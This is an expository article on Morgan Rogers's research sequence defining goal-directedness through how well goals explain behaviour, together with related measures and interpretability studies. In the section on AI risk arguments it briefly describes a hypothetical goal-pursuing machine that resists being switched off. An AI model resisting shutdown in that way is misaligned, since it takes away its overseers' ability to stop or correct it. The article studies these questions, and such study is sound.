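# Morgan Rogers on measuring goal-directedness by how well goals explain behaviour

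## The question Rogers set out to answer

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at some goal. A footballer chasing a ball seems to have much of it and the ball very little, while a thermostat is somewhere in between and harder to place. Psychologists and biologists use the idea, as do people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence, because many of their arguments concern machines that pursue goals of their own. There is no agreed definition, and in 2022 the mathematician Morgan Rogers spent seven months looking for one. Rogers published the work in stages on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers post. The resulting sequence, *Goal-directedness via explanations*, is based on the idea that behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that goals explain it better than other kinds of explanation do.

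The posts contain almost no biographical information about Rogers. A Morgan Rogers at LIPN, a laboratory of the Université Sorbonne Paris-Nord, gave a talk in November 2023 called *A topos theory travel guide*. Topos theory is a branch of category theory, the general mathematics of structures and the maps between them. The *Morgan Rogers* page on the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists papers in the same field from 2021 to 2024. This is very probably the same person, since the sequence draws freely on category theory and abstract algebra.

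The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the project and Adam Shimi supervised it, as Rogers explained in the preliminary post, *Goal-directedness: my baseline beliefs* (2022). Shimi had come to AI alignment from theoretical computer science and had been writing about goal-directedness since 2020. The fund has since closed, and a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to the EA Funds notice *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

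Rogers meant to report progress every two weeks, partly to stay accountable, but the gaps between posts ranged from about five weeks to fifteen. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* index dates the preliminary post, on Rogers's starting beliefs, to 8 January 2022. Four numbered posts followed. The first, on 14 February, discusses how to judge an explanation by its accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity. *Goal-directedness: imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs*, posted on 19 March, includes the agent's limitations in the explanation, so that a goal can explain the behaviour of an agent that is bad at reaching it. Rogers wrote about complexity in general on 2 July, and on 18 August about relative complexity, which is the complexity of building one thing when another is already available.

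The sequence stops there. Rogers wrote in August that the funding had ended and that the rest would follow in the coming months, written as a hobby, and would finally put the pieces together. LessWrong's index, which runs to April 2026, lists no later post by Rogers.

### Why the risk arguments need a definition

Rogers wanted a formal concept of goal-directedness as a basis for analysing philosophical arguments about the risks from AI. Rohin Shah (2018) set out one such argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which he called the Misspecified Goal argument. According to this argument, very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if the designers got those goals even slightly wrong, the systems will end up working against us. A familiar example is the worry that a machine with the goal of fetching coffee will resist anyone who tries to turn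 it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. We can make this prediction from the goal alone, without having watched the machine in that situation.

Shah used two players of noughts and crosses to illustrate what a goal adds. One works out its best move from the rules by searching ahead, while the other looks its move up in a large table. They play identically until somebody changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching player still plays perfectly after the change, but the table-reader starts losing. Only the searching player seems to have been trying to win, and no number of ordinary games would have shown the difference. Anyone who defines goal-directedness by behaviour therefore has to consider what the system would do in circumstances that have not yet come up.

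Goal-directedness can't be defined as search, though. An agent could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A, and Shah did not want to count that as a goal. Many humans also pursue goals without having a goal written into their brains that they consult when choosing what to do.

Shah also saw that saying a system "is pursuing a goal" may reflect how little the speaker knows more than how the system works. The goal might predict precisely what the system will do in new situations. Or we might know so little about the system that a goal is just the best model we have, as when people explained rain and wind by the will of a god. In the second case the argument for catastrophe is much weaker, because it applies a model we adopted out of ignorance to extreme situations, where we should be very unsure.

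A commenter under Shah's post offered a version of the argument that avoids this difficulty. The commenter argued that some humans are goal-directed at least some of the time, and that they will want machines that achieve goals better than they can. Their rivals will then build similar machines to keep up. Shah thought this was a good argument, but that it left other solutions besides learning to specify goals correctly. For example, people might build useful systems that are less goal-directed. To do that on purpose, they would need a way to tell which systems are less goal-directed.

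Researchers still want a definition for much the same reason. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) justified their measure on the grounds that many concerns about harm from AI involve goal-directedness. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) describes goal-directed behaviour as "increasingly central" to debates about advanced AI.

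### Every behaviour maximises something

An obvious way to make "pursues a goal" precise is to use a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent's world from the mathematics of decision-making. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, and a reward function. The reward function represents the goal by assigning numbers to states or, in a more general version, to whole histories of states. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward on average. If every action has one definite result, the world can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each state and an arrow for each action.

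Suppose a robot moves along a row of three rooms, numbered 1 to 3. At each step it goes left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. With two actions available in each room, there are 2³ = 8 policies that depend only on the current room. Room 3 has a charger, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends there and 0 for every other step. The best policy is to go right in every room, which takes the robot to room 3 as fast as possible and keeps it there, collecting reward. "It wants to be in room 3" is a natural explanation of this behaviour, and it also predicts what the robot will do if somebody carries it back to room 1.

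Suppose instead that the robot starts in room 1 and over six steps visits rooms 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. This behaviour has no obvious purpose, and each time the robot is in room 2 it does something different from the time before. Yet the behaviour is perfect under a reward function that gives 1 to the history 1-2-1-2-3-2-1 and 0 to every other history. Six choices between left and right allow 2⁶ = 64 histories, and the robot produced the only one that earns a reward.

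The same trick works for any path in any such world. If the floor is slippery, so that chance affects where the robot goes, we can reward each step on which it takes the action its policy prescribes. Rogers credits the general result to Shah, who used it to argue that maximising some reward function cannot be what we mean by pursuing a goal. An even simpler way to reach the same conclusion is to give every history the same reward, which makes all behaviour optimal.

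We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximises something. The robot that heads for the charger differs from the robot that wanders in the size of the goal needed to explain its behaviour. The goal "be in room 3" stays the same length however long we watch, but a reward function made to fit the wandering robot has to contain its entire path, which is six left-or-right choices after six steps and six hundred after six hundred. That function is as complex as the behaviour it explains, as Rogers observed, so we might as well have written the behaviour down. A function fitted to the first six steps also gives no hint about the seventh, so its accuracy is limited to what we have already observed.

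### Goals as explanations

Some goal always fits the behaviour, so once complexity counts, the question is whether bringing in a goal is worth the complexity it adds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked a very similar question in *The Intentional Stance*, where he described three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses what the parts are for, as when an engineer treats a circuit as a set of logic gates and ignores the voltages. The intentional stance credits the system with beliefs and desires and assumes it will act rationally on them. Dennett applied the intentional stance mainly to people, but he was willing to apply it to thermostats too. He thought moving to a higher stance was justified if it gave better predictions, or equally good ones with less effort. For Dennett, any system that the intentional stance predicts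 well is a true believer, whatever goes on inside it.

The idea reached Rogers through a literature review that Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published in January 2021. They sorted existing intuitions about goal-directedness under five headings (what goals are, explainability, generalisation, far-sightedness and competence) and drew from each a test for any proposed definition. To pass the explainability test, a definition must provide a way of explaining systems by their goals, and the advantage of such explanations over mechanical ones must grow as goal-directedness grows. The reviewers also quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who defined goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour "more easily explained via its effects than via its cause". For example, the simplest explanation of a football's flight is Newton's laws, while the simplest explanation of the player's kick is that she wanted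 to score.

Rogers in effect turned this test into a definition. In the first version, from January 2022, an agent is goal-directed to the extent that its goals explain its behaviour more efficiently or simply than "any explicit/mechanistic description" does. The working definition used in the numbered posts, which Rogers called informal, dates from 14 February. By this definition, the degree of goal-directedness depends on how much "better" we can explain what the agent does by supposing that it has a goal than by using "other types of explanation". Changing "simply" to "better" lets accuracy and explanatory power count alongside simplicity, and the new version also compares goals with a wider range of explanations. Both versions are comparative, so a goal that explains a system's behaviour very well indicates little goal-directedness if a short algorithm explains it just as well.

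Shah commented on a draft of the review that explainability was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but he did not think the resulting definition could reveal much about AI risk. The reviewers replied that our intuitions are better calibrated for systems we can explain by goals, so scenarios involving those systems deserve more credence. This answer is weak because it concerns how far to trust our predictions about a system and does not settle whether the system is dangerous. Rogers postponed that question but hoped eventually to find out whether goal-directedness in itself creates the catastrophic problems that people attribute to badly aligned optimisers.

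A definition of this kind also depends on who is explaining the behaviour. Rogers accepted this from the beginning, noting that falling objects became far easier to explain once physicists had the notion of gravity, so new information about the world can make a system appear goal-directed or stop it from appearing so. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches a similar position after considering both behavioural measures and attempts to find goals inside a system. It argues that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

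### What Rogers expected to find

Before starting, Rogers wrote down some expectations to see later how the research had changed them. One was that goal-directedness is a spectrum that collapses for very simple systems. Saying that a ball falls because it "wants" to accelerate towards the ground is about as simple as describing the fall, so neither account has an advantage to measure. Rogers expected goal-directed behaviour to become rarer and easier to identify as behaviour and environment grow more complex.

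For this reason Rogers was not worried by Shah's twitching robot, which does nothing but twitch, yet is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly those twitches. If the twitching is regular, a mechanical description is as short as the goal. If it is random, the goal has to list every twitch. Rogers guessed that purely random behaviour would lie at one extreme of the spectrum, but warned that this depends on what "purely random" means.

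A reader of the preliminary post suggested calling a system goal-directed if it reliably reaches a narrow range of states from a broad range of starting points. By this measure, a ball that always rolls to the bottom of a basin scores higher than a ball on random terrain. Rogers liked the idea of measuring the size of the target. But the slope of the basin explains the rolling as simply as any desire to be at the bottom would, so under Rogers's own definition the basin should make the ball only slightly more goal-directed, if at all.

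Rogers hoped to measure goal-directedness with a number that could be computed in at least one standard setting, such as Markov decision processes, and was mostly independent of the agent's competence. Of the definitions in the review, Vanessa Kosoy's stood out because it already gave numerical values. The number should also be "approximately continuous", meaning that a small change in the environment, the behaviour or the available information should change it only slightly. Rogers thought that a notion without this property would be useless, and that requiring it might help to refine the candidates.

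Hidden properties seemed the most likely source of trouble. Rogers imagined an agent that collects some of several apparently identical objects and leaves the rest, seemingly at random. If the explanation can include a hidden property that only the collected objects have, the behaviour has a simple goal. Suppose the agent takes four of ten boxes. There are 210 ways to choose four boxes from ten, so recording the choice takes about 7.7 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. "It collects the boxes with property P" is shorter, but if we invented P to fit the choice, we still have to record which boxes have P, which takes the same 7.7 bits. P improves the explanation only if we can detect it in some other way, or if it predicts which of the next ten boxes the agent will take. Rogers noted that one existing definition already relies on such a hidden property, an unknown numerical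 utility attached to the states of a Markov decision process.

Such cases are hard to reconcile with the demand for continuity. If somebody discovers that the four boxes are magnetic, that one fact turns a baffling selection into an obvious goal. Rogers hoped that extra details like this would not in practice "tip the balance very much". He gives no argument for that hope in the January post, and his own example of gravity suggests that a single discovery can tip the balance a lot.

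## Scoring an explanation by accuracy, power and simplicity

The working definition depends on what makes one explanation "better" than another. Rogers's first numbered post collects mathematical tools for measuring accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity. We judge accuracy and power by comparing an explanation's predictions with the observed behaviour, while simplicity depends only on the explanation itself. Rogers did not expect to find one correct way of scoring explanations and left most of the choices open, so the formulas in the post are only candidates.

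### Accuracy

Suppose first that each explanation predicts exactly one behaviour. Let f(e) be the behaviour that explanation e predicts and o be what the agent does. The closer f(e) is to o, the more accurate the explanation. Rogers called this an extrinsic measurement because it ignores both the content of the explanation and the inner workings of the agent. If the behaviours are paths across a floor, the distance between them might be the average gap between the predicted and actual positions. Other distances can rank predictions differently. For example, one prediction might follow the agent's path exactly but always a step late, while another is exactly right half the time and occasionally wildly wrong. Which one is more accurate depends on the distance we choose.

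Extrinsic measurement works badly for goals when an agent gets stuck far from the best result, as a wasp does in a sugar trap. Rogers's alternative, evaluative measurement, uses the reward function to score the behaviour directly. For an explanation e, f(e) gives every possible behaviour a score from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of e is f(e)(o), the normalised reward that the observed behaviour o earns. For example, if the goal of the robot that wandered between three rooms for six steps is to be in room 3, its behaviour earns a reward of 1. The best possible path earns 5, so the goal's accuracy is 1/5.

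Rogers suggested requiring each reward function to give at least one behaviour a score of 0, to exclude functions that treat all behaviours alike. But a function that rewards only the robot's exact path passes this test and has an accuracy of 1, so only the simplicity criterion can count against it.

Many goals have more than one optimal behaviour. For these, we can measure the distance from the observed behaviour to each optimal one and take the smallest, the largest, or a weighted average. Taking the smallest favours vague explanations, because a goal for which every behaviour is optimal always has a distance of zero.

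Rogers's probabilistic version deals with vagueness automatically. Each explanation now supplies a probability density f(e) over behaviours, a function b represents the observed behaviour, and the accuracy is

∫ f(e)(x) b(x) dμ(x)

where μ measures the size of sets of behaviours. If there are finitely many behaviours, μ can simply count them, and the integral becomes a sum. The density has to total 1, so an explanation that permits many behaviours must spread its probability thinly. One that allows all 64 of the robot's possible histories equally gives only 1/64 to the history that occurred.

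Rogers wrote that this integral lies between 0 and 1, but we can guarantee that only if b never exceeds 1. If b is 1 for behaviours that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, the integral is the probability that the explanation gave to what happened. But Rogers also suggests turning observations into a distribution, and a density can be greater than 1. Suppose the observed distribution makes a robot equally likely to stop anywhere in a half-metre stretch, and the explanation predicts the same distribution. Both densities are 2 per metre, so the accuracy is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2. In centimetres it would be 0.02, so the number is useful only for comparing explanations in the same units.

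The formula can also score a less accurate explanation above an accurate one, even when there are only two possible behaviours. If a robot goes left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, an explanation with exactly those proportions scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while "it always goes left" scores 0.6. Averaging the logarithm of the predicted probability avoids this problem, because that average is highest when the predicted proportions are the true ones.

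### Explanatory power

An explanation can be accurate and still weak because it covers only some aspects of the behaviour. Rogers's example is a charged particle in a box with a vertical magnetic field. Newtonian gravity predicts the particle's vertical motion but little of its horizontal motion. We might measure power by counting the dimensions of behaviour that an explanation predicts, but this count has no upper limit because the possible vertical paths alone form an infinite-dimensional space. Rogers pointed to a local notion of dimension as a remedy but did not expect to need it for small examples.

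An explanation can also fail outside a limited range of conditions, which Rogers called its scope. To measure scope, let p stand for the conditions, e(p) for the explanation as it applies under them, and η for a probability distribution over conditions. The post gives the formula

Q = ∫ ∫ f(e(p))(b) dμ(b) dη(p)

This can't be what Rogers intended. The observed behaviour has dropped out, since b is now only the variable of integration. The density f(e(p)) totals 1 over all behaviours and η totals 1 over all conditions, so Q equals 1 for every explanation, good or bad. To repair it, write b_p for the behaviour observed under conditions p:

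Q(e) = ∫ ∫ f(e(p))(x) b_p(x) dμ(x) dη(p)

Q is an explanation's average accuracy over the range of conditions, which matches Rogers's description. An explanation with an accuracy of 0.9 in daylight and 0.3 in the dark has a Q of 0.72 if 70% of the cases are in daylight.

Rogers let η stand either for how often we expect each condition or for how often we have observed it. The choice matters for the arguments about risk because they concern situations that have not yet come up, which get no weight if η reflects only past observations. We also have to list the relevant conditions in advance, but Rogers noted that physicists have often discovered an unknown variable only because an explanation unexpectedly failed.

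### Plotting accuracy against complexity

To account for simplicity, Rogers proposed plotting every explanation of a given kind as a point, with complexity on one axis and accuracy combined with power on the other. The edge of the points shows the best accuracy at each level of complexity. If the behaviour is aimed at a goal, a small increase in the goal's complexity should greatly improve accuracy; otherwise, only complicated goals will fit. We then draw the same plot for another kind of explanation, such as algorithms, and compare the two edges. Rogers drew the axes but plotted no data, not knowing what a typical shape would be.

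A single goal might do badly only because we chose the wrong one, and a single algorithm might do badly because we wrote it clumsily, so it makes sense to compare whole classes. The edge is the best each class can do. Comparing edges also lets us put off deciding how much extra accuracy justifies one more bit of complexity, unless the edges cross. If they do, goals are better at some levels of complexity and worse at others, and neither class is better overall. Rogers allowed for this in a later edit, suggesting that a partial ordering of explanations might be enough.

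A small example, not taken from Rogers, shows how the comparison works. A robot lives on a line of nine cells. At each step it can go left, go right or stay, and wherever it starts, it walks to cell 5 and stays there. Naming its goal means picking one cell out of nine, which takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the goal predicts the right move in all nine cells. The rival explanation is a table that lists the move for each cell. Each entry is a choice among three moves and takes about 1.6 bits, so the full table takes 14.3 bits. A table limited to 3.2 bits has room for only two entries. If we guess the other seven moves at random, we get (2 + 7/3)/9, or 48%, of the moves right on average. Each further entry adds about 7 percentage points, so the table matches the goal's 100% accuracy only when it is complete.

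*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a different measure that gives the same answer here. It compares the probability of getting a policy by choosing one at random with the probability of getting it by choosing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible tables for the nine cells, and only nine of them describe walking to some cell and staying there. The robot's policy has a probability of 1/9 if we choose a target cell at random, and 1/19,683 if we choose a table at random. The ratio is 2,187, or about 2 to the power 11.1, and 11.1 bits is exactly the difference between the number of bits needed to specify the table and the number needed to specify the goal.

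The robot looks very goal-directed when we compare the goal with a table, but a table is a weak alternative explanation. A stronger one is the rule "go right if you are below cell 5, left if you are above it, and otherwise stay". We only have to specify the number 5, so the rule takes 3.2 bits to describe, the same as the goal, and it predicts the same nine moves. Compared with rules of this kind, the robot shows no goal-directedness. The result depends on which alternatives we include, and Rogers's definition refers only to "other types of explanation" without specifying which ones.

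Testing the robot in new conditions can show whether the goal or the rule explains its behaviour better. Suppose we put a wall between cells 3 and 4 and open a way round it through a second row of cells. A robot that is trying to reach cell 5 should take the detour, whereas one that follows the rule should keep pushing against the wall. If the robot takes the detour, the goal explains this without any additions, while the rule needs an extra clause for this wall and others for later layouts. The rule is the better explanation if the robot keeps pushing against the wall.

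Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, varied obstacles in a similar way. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on grids of different sizes. On open grids all its moves were optimal, but on the most maze-like ones only 66.6% were. The perfect score on open grids is weak evidence of planning, because any step towards the goal is optimal when nothing is in the way. The mazes are more informative, but the researchers compared the moves only with optimal ones. We would also need to know whether a crude rule such as "move closer if you can" predicts the mistakes better than the goal does.

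### Simple behaviour, physics and causes

Michele Campolo, who co-wrote the 2021 literature review, had already linked goals to short descriptions. A typical table of moves grows with the number of situations it covers, but a goal such as "leave the maze" doesn't, because the same short procedure can find the exit in a larger maze and assign it a reward. Campolo therefore judged whether an agent has a goal by the complexity of the reward function relative to the size of the environment. He also warned that if an agent works out its whole policy from a short description of its goal, a small error in that description can produce arbitrarily large errors in what the agent does.

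Shah objected that a short description is not sufficient for goal-directedness. An agent that always chooses action A has an extremely simple policy, but he would not call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, and explained that such an agent does nothing to make sure it can still perform A if something goes wrong. A commenter suggested that the goal was too local, since it concerned only the agent's own output. Rogers's comparative definition rules out this agent more directly, as it does the robot that twitches regularly, because the goal is no shorter than the mechanical description.

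Another reader asked Rogers why physics wouldn't always be the best explanation. The Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles, is compact and in principle covers any behaviour on Earth. Rogers agreed that it would count as a very good explanation under the three criteria, and that they don't account for the impossibility of computing its predictions. He replied that he would compare goals only with algorithms or similar explanations. Goals might be harder to compute with, but he expected the difference to be fairly uniform, so he could ignore it until later.

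That expectation looks doubtful. Stating the goal of winning at chess takes a few words, but deriving perfect play from it takes an impossibly long search, whereas the search on our line of nine cells is trivial. A commenter on Campolo's post raised the same problem with a chess program that learns by playing itself. Recognising checkmate might take 100 bytes of code, the training program 50,000 bytes and the finished neural network a billion. The shortest program that produces the player is then about 50,000 bytes long, even if training takes months, so a measure based on length alone leaves out all that computation.

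Somebody at a conference suggested to Rogers that we also prefer explanations that identify causes. Einstein explained the jittering of pollen grains in water by collisions with molecules, which seems better than describing the motion as a random walk. Rogers was not sure whether this was a new criterion or a hidden part of explanatory power. Much of it seems to fit under explanatory power, because Einstein's theory predicts how the jittering changes with temperature and grain size, and so stays accurate over a wider range of conditions. The repaired formula for Q would give it a higher score for this, provided η includes conditions we create by intervening.

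### What happens inside the agent

Rogers held that finding out which algorithm a robot really runs would not change the score of any explanation. The real algorithm would score higher than a proposed one if it explained the behaviour better, but a simpler proposed algorithm with the same effects would be the better explanation even though it is false. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise interprets only a system's external behaviour and accepts that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

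*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from 2021, sets out the alternative, in which an agent is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate its internals into a goal and a process that optimises for it. The post conjectures that, given sufficiently complicated goals and diverse environments, agents that behave as if they had a goal will also have one inside. It says that two maze-solvers can behave alike even if one searches and the other relies on rules of thumb. Shimi replied in the comments that the internal difference is irrelevant if two agents behave alike in all situations. It matters when they behave alike in every situation we have tested but differ elsewhere, like Shah's two players of noughts and crosses. This seems right, and it leaves a practical reason to examine an agent's internals.

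Researchers can now do some of this looking. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence from inside an agent's network that the agent, trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, plans its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies parts of a Sokoban network that activate for squares from which the agent would push a box in a particular direction. Both papers concern plans, and finding the goal behind a plan is a further step.

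Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, came closer to it. They gave a language model with 32 billion parameters 253 coding tasks of two to four steps each, and found 122 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, whose output encodes the next step. Three tokens before the model began a step, the researchers could turn this output into a correct description of the step at least 90% of the time, counting partial matches. When they inserted the output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there in up to 96% of cases. But stopping these heads from reading the task did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when the researchers blocked 250 heads. They propose that the model keeps rereading its goal from the prompt as it works, rather than storing it.

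This last proposal fits an argument in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal need not lie wholly inside the agent. The paper also argues that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. It describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then using classifiers to try to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a problem for a general goal detector, but it does not rule out finding goals in a single network, where Sen Sharma and colleagues could test the encoding by moving it.

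Arghal and colleagues used a model's internal activity to reinterpret its mistakes. They trained a classifier to reconstruct, from that activity, the map the model seemed to be acting on. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be luck, since the reconstructed maps were blurred and the model's moves overall fitted the real grid slightly better. Changing the activity in single layers also failed to change the model's behaviour, so we don't know that it was using the maps. Even if it was, the finding fits Rogers's scheme, because a goal combined with a mistaken map predicts more of the behaviour than the goal alone but is a less simple explanation, since it has to describe the map too.

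### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure of MacDermott and colleagues, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, puts a number on how well a goal predicts behaviour. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. For each level of success the mouse might have, they find the policy that reaches this level while being otherwise as random as possible. They then choose the level whose policy best predicts what the mouse does. In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

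MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D) − log 1/n ) ]

The maximum is over these random-as-possible policies π′, the sum is over the decisions D, and n is the number of options at each decision. The term π′(D) is the probability that π′ assigns to the option the agent took, given the agent's situation.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the cheese's location predicts both behaviours equally well.

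MEG differs from Rogers's definition mainly in using pure chance as its baseline. It measures how much better a goal predicts the behaviour than random guessing does, whereas Rogers compares the goal with other explanations. Suppose our robot makes one decision in each of the nine cells, and each move is the single best one for reaching cell 5. The robot then gets the maximum score, 14.3 bits. The equally short rule doesn't change this score, although it would mean that the robot is not goal-directed under Rogers's definition.

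MEG has no penalty for complex goals either. When the goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, and enlarging the class can raise that score but never lower it. To stop every policy from looking perfectly goal-directed, MacDermott and colleagues restrict what goals can be about. In their experiments, a goal can depend on the states of the world but not on the agent's own actions. They mention a complexity penalty as an alternative, and Xu and Rivera note that Kosoy's definition similarly favours simple goals. The restriction also stops the agent that always chooses A from looking perfectly goal-directed, as long as goals cannot be about A. But the researcher has to choose the right variables, and a system will score misleadingly low if its real goal concerns something the researcher left out.

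They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. In one experiment they made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were optimal. The score for the actual goal mostly fell as the goal included more squares, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. The search's score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its path well. With one goal square, the search scored lower than the actual goal. This can happen because the search may miss the best utility function, so its score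 is only a lower bound.

In the other experiment, the agent took random actions some of the time. With one random action in ten, the score for the actual goal was only 2.4, and with five in ten it was 0.20. So MEG depends heavily on competence, which Rogers wanted to avoid. It also lacks the continuity Rogers hoped for. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first move and so end up in different parts of the world.

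Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of competence in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Like Rogers's evaluative accuracy, their measure is based on the reward the agent earns, but an agent gets full marks if it does as well as its own abilities allow, and 0 if it behaves randomly. To estimate these abilities, they tested models separately on parts of a task, such as measuring the height of a block with a noisy instrument. They then gave the models the whole task, such as building the tallest tower of two blocks. Most of the eight models they tested in early 2025 fell short of full marks, often because the models took fewer measurements than when measuring was the only task. The prompt stated the goal, so the experimenters did not have to choose between goals, and their calculation did not include the goal's complexity or any rival explanation.

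## Separating what an agent wants from how well it performs

When a wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water, the natural explanation is that it wanted the sugar. But a wasp that pursued sugar perfectly would avoid the trap, because it can't collect any more once it dies there. The explanation that the wasp wants to be in the trap predicts its flight better and is just as short. Rogers found that this explanation scores better under most reasonable ways of measuring accuracy, power and complexity, although we have good reason to think that wasps don't want to be trapped. Scoring the wasp by the reward it earns doesn't help much either, since it gets only a little of the available sugar but would fully achieve the goal of being trapped.

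A chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent raises the same difficulty. If the gap in skill is large enough, the goal of losing might score higher than the goal of winning. Shimi had made a similar point in *Focus* (2020) about DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo consistently loses to the stronger AlphaZero but is still trying to win. Shimi suggested training a standard learning algorithm towards a goal with varying amounts of resources, and measuring how close a system's policy comes to any of the resulting policies. One critic doubted this method because such algorithms usually cope badly with new situations, and coping with them seems central to having a goal.

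The chess problem is worst when we look only at results. A player who wanted to lose would give away its queen, so we could often tell from the moves whether a losing player was trying to lose. Looking at actions also accounts for bad luck. In Rogers's example, a zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can should count as equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it. A reader gave the example of a golfer who aims to the right to avoid the sand and lands in a pond. The change of aim is evidence of a goal even though the shot fails. The wasp is a harder case because its actions themselves differ from those of an ideal sugar collector.

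Rogers wanted goal-directedness to be mostly independent of competence, but conceded that some connection is inevitable. An agent with a goal and no idea how to achieve it might act more or less at random, making the goal hard to detect.

### Adding the agent's limits to the explanation

Rogers's remedy is to describe the agent's limits along with its goal. The explanation then predicts that the agent will do the best it can within those limits. It has four layers: a change from the observer's model of the world to the agent's, a goal, limits on knowledge, and limits on reasoning. The default is perfect rationality in the agent's beliefs, knowledge and reasoning, and each departure from it makes the explanation more complex.

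The observer's own model is the base model, and the model that an explanation attributes to the agent is the explainer model. Rogers illustrated the difference with Shallow Green, an invented chess program much weaker than IBM's Deep Blue. Shallow Green has memorised how to win certain endgames, including one with a single knight, but it treats its two knights as different pieces. It therefore distinguishes two positions that the observer considers the same. If the knight left on the board is not the one in the memorised endgame, Shallow Green may fail to recognise the position and go on to lose.

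Describing this mistake requires splitting one state of the base model into two. A function can merge states but can't split them, because it sends each state to exactly one state. Rogers therefore wanted the transformations between models to be relations, which can link one state to several. The transformations also have to cover mistakes about actions, such as not knowing that castling is possible. The models and transformations form a category, and an explainer model is a model M′ together with a transformation M → M′ from the base model M. Rogers mentioned two candidates for the category, Stuart Armstrong's generalized models and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, but did not choose between them. An explanation could also spread probability over several explainer models, or let the model change as the agent learns.

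The goal comes next. Rogers first defines it as a reward function on the base model and then carries its values over to the explainer model. Suppose poisonous berries have a reward of −100 and sweet berries a reward of +2, and an animal can't tell them apart. If a fraction p of the plants is poisonous, the expected reward from eating a berry is

−100p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 102p

This is negative once p exceeds 1/51. Avoiding all the berries is then sensible, even though an observer who can tell them apart sees the animal passing up good food. Rogers put the threshold at about one plant in fifty. If the animal can eat something else worth +1, it should avoid the berries as soon as p exceeds 1/102.

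A dislike of berries would explain the animal's avoidance just as simply as confusing them with poisonous plants. To tell which explanation is right, we would have to watch the animal in places with different proportions of poisonous plants. If it confuses the plants, it should start eating once it has had time to learn that poison is rare. The calculation also uses the frequency of each plant, which belongs to the agent's knowledge, so the layers are not fully separate, and Rogers acknowledged that they tend to overlap.

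A reader questioned whether goals should start in the base model, since the goal that explains an agent's behaviour seems to be the one in the agent's own model. The reader also proposed that the explainer model and its goal should fit inside the base model and be recoverable from it. This would tie the explanation to something in the physical system, but it would not always pick out one goal. For example, a thermostat might be controlling the temperature of a room or of the whole house.

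Limits on knowledge concern which state the agent thinks it is in. In liar's dice, players hide their dice and make claims about all the dice on the table. If an opponent has five hidden dice, the chance that at least one shows a six is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. A perfectly rational player would start from that figure, but a human player might think a six less likely because several came up in the last round. Rogers would include both the correct distribution and the player's deviation from it. When the rules don't fix the distribution, as with a blurred camera, the default is the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know about the agent's limits. MacDermott and colleagues apply the same principle to policies.

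The last layer describes how well the agent reasons from what it knows. Deep Blue can examine more positions than Shallow Green, and it also judges them better. A single number can express how many positions a player can examine per move at most, but describing its judgement means specifying how it evaluates a position. A weak player might just count the pieces on each side.

In the base model of the wasp example, a wasp that enters the trap has almost no chance of escaping. That chance is higher in the explainer model, and the goal is to bring food back to the nest. To use invented numbers, suppose the sugar in the trap is worth 10, the nectar in a nearby flower is worth 3, and food counts only if it reaches the nest. With a 1% chance of escape, the trap is worth 0.1, so the flower is the better choice. A wasp that puts its chance at 90% values the trap at 9 and flies in.

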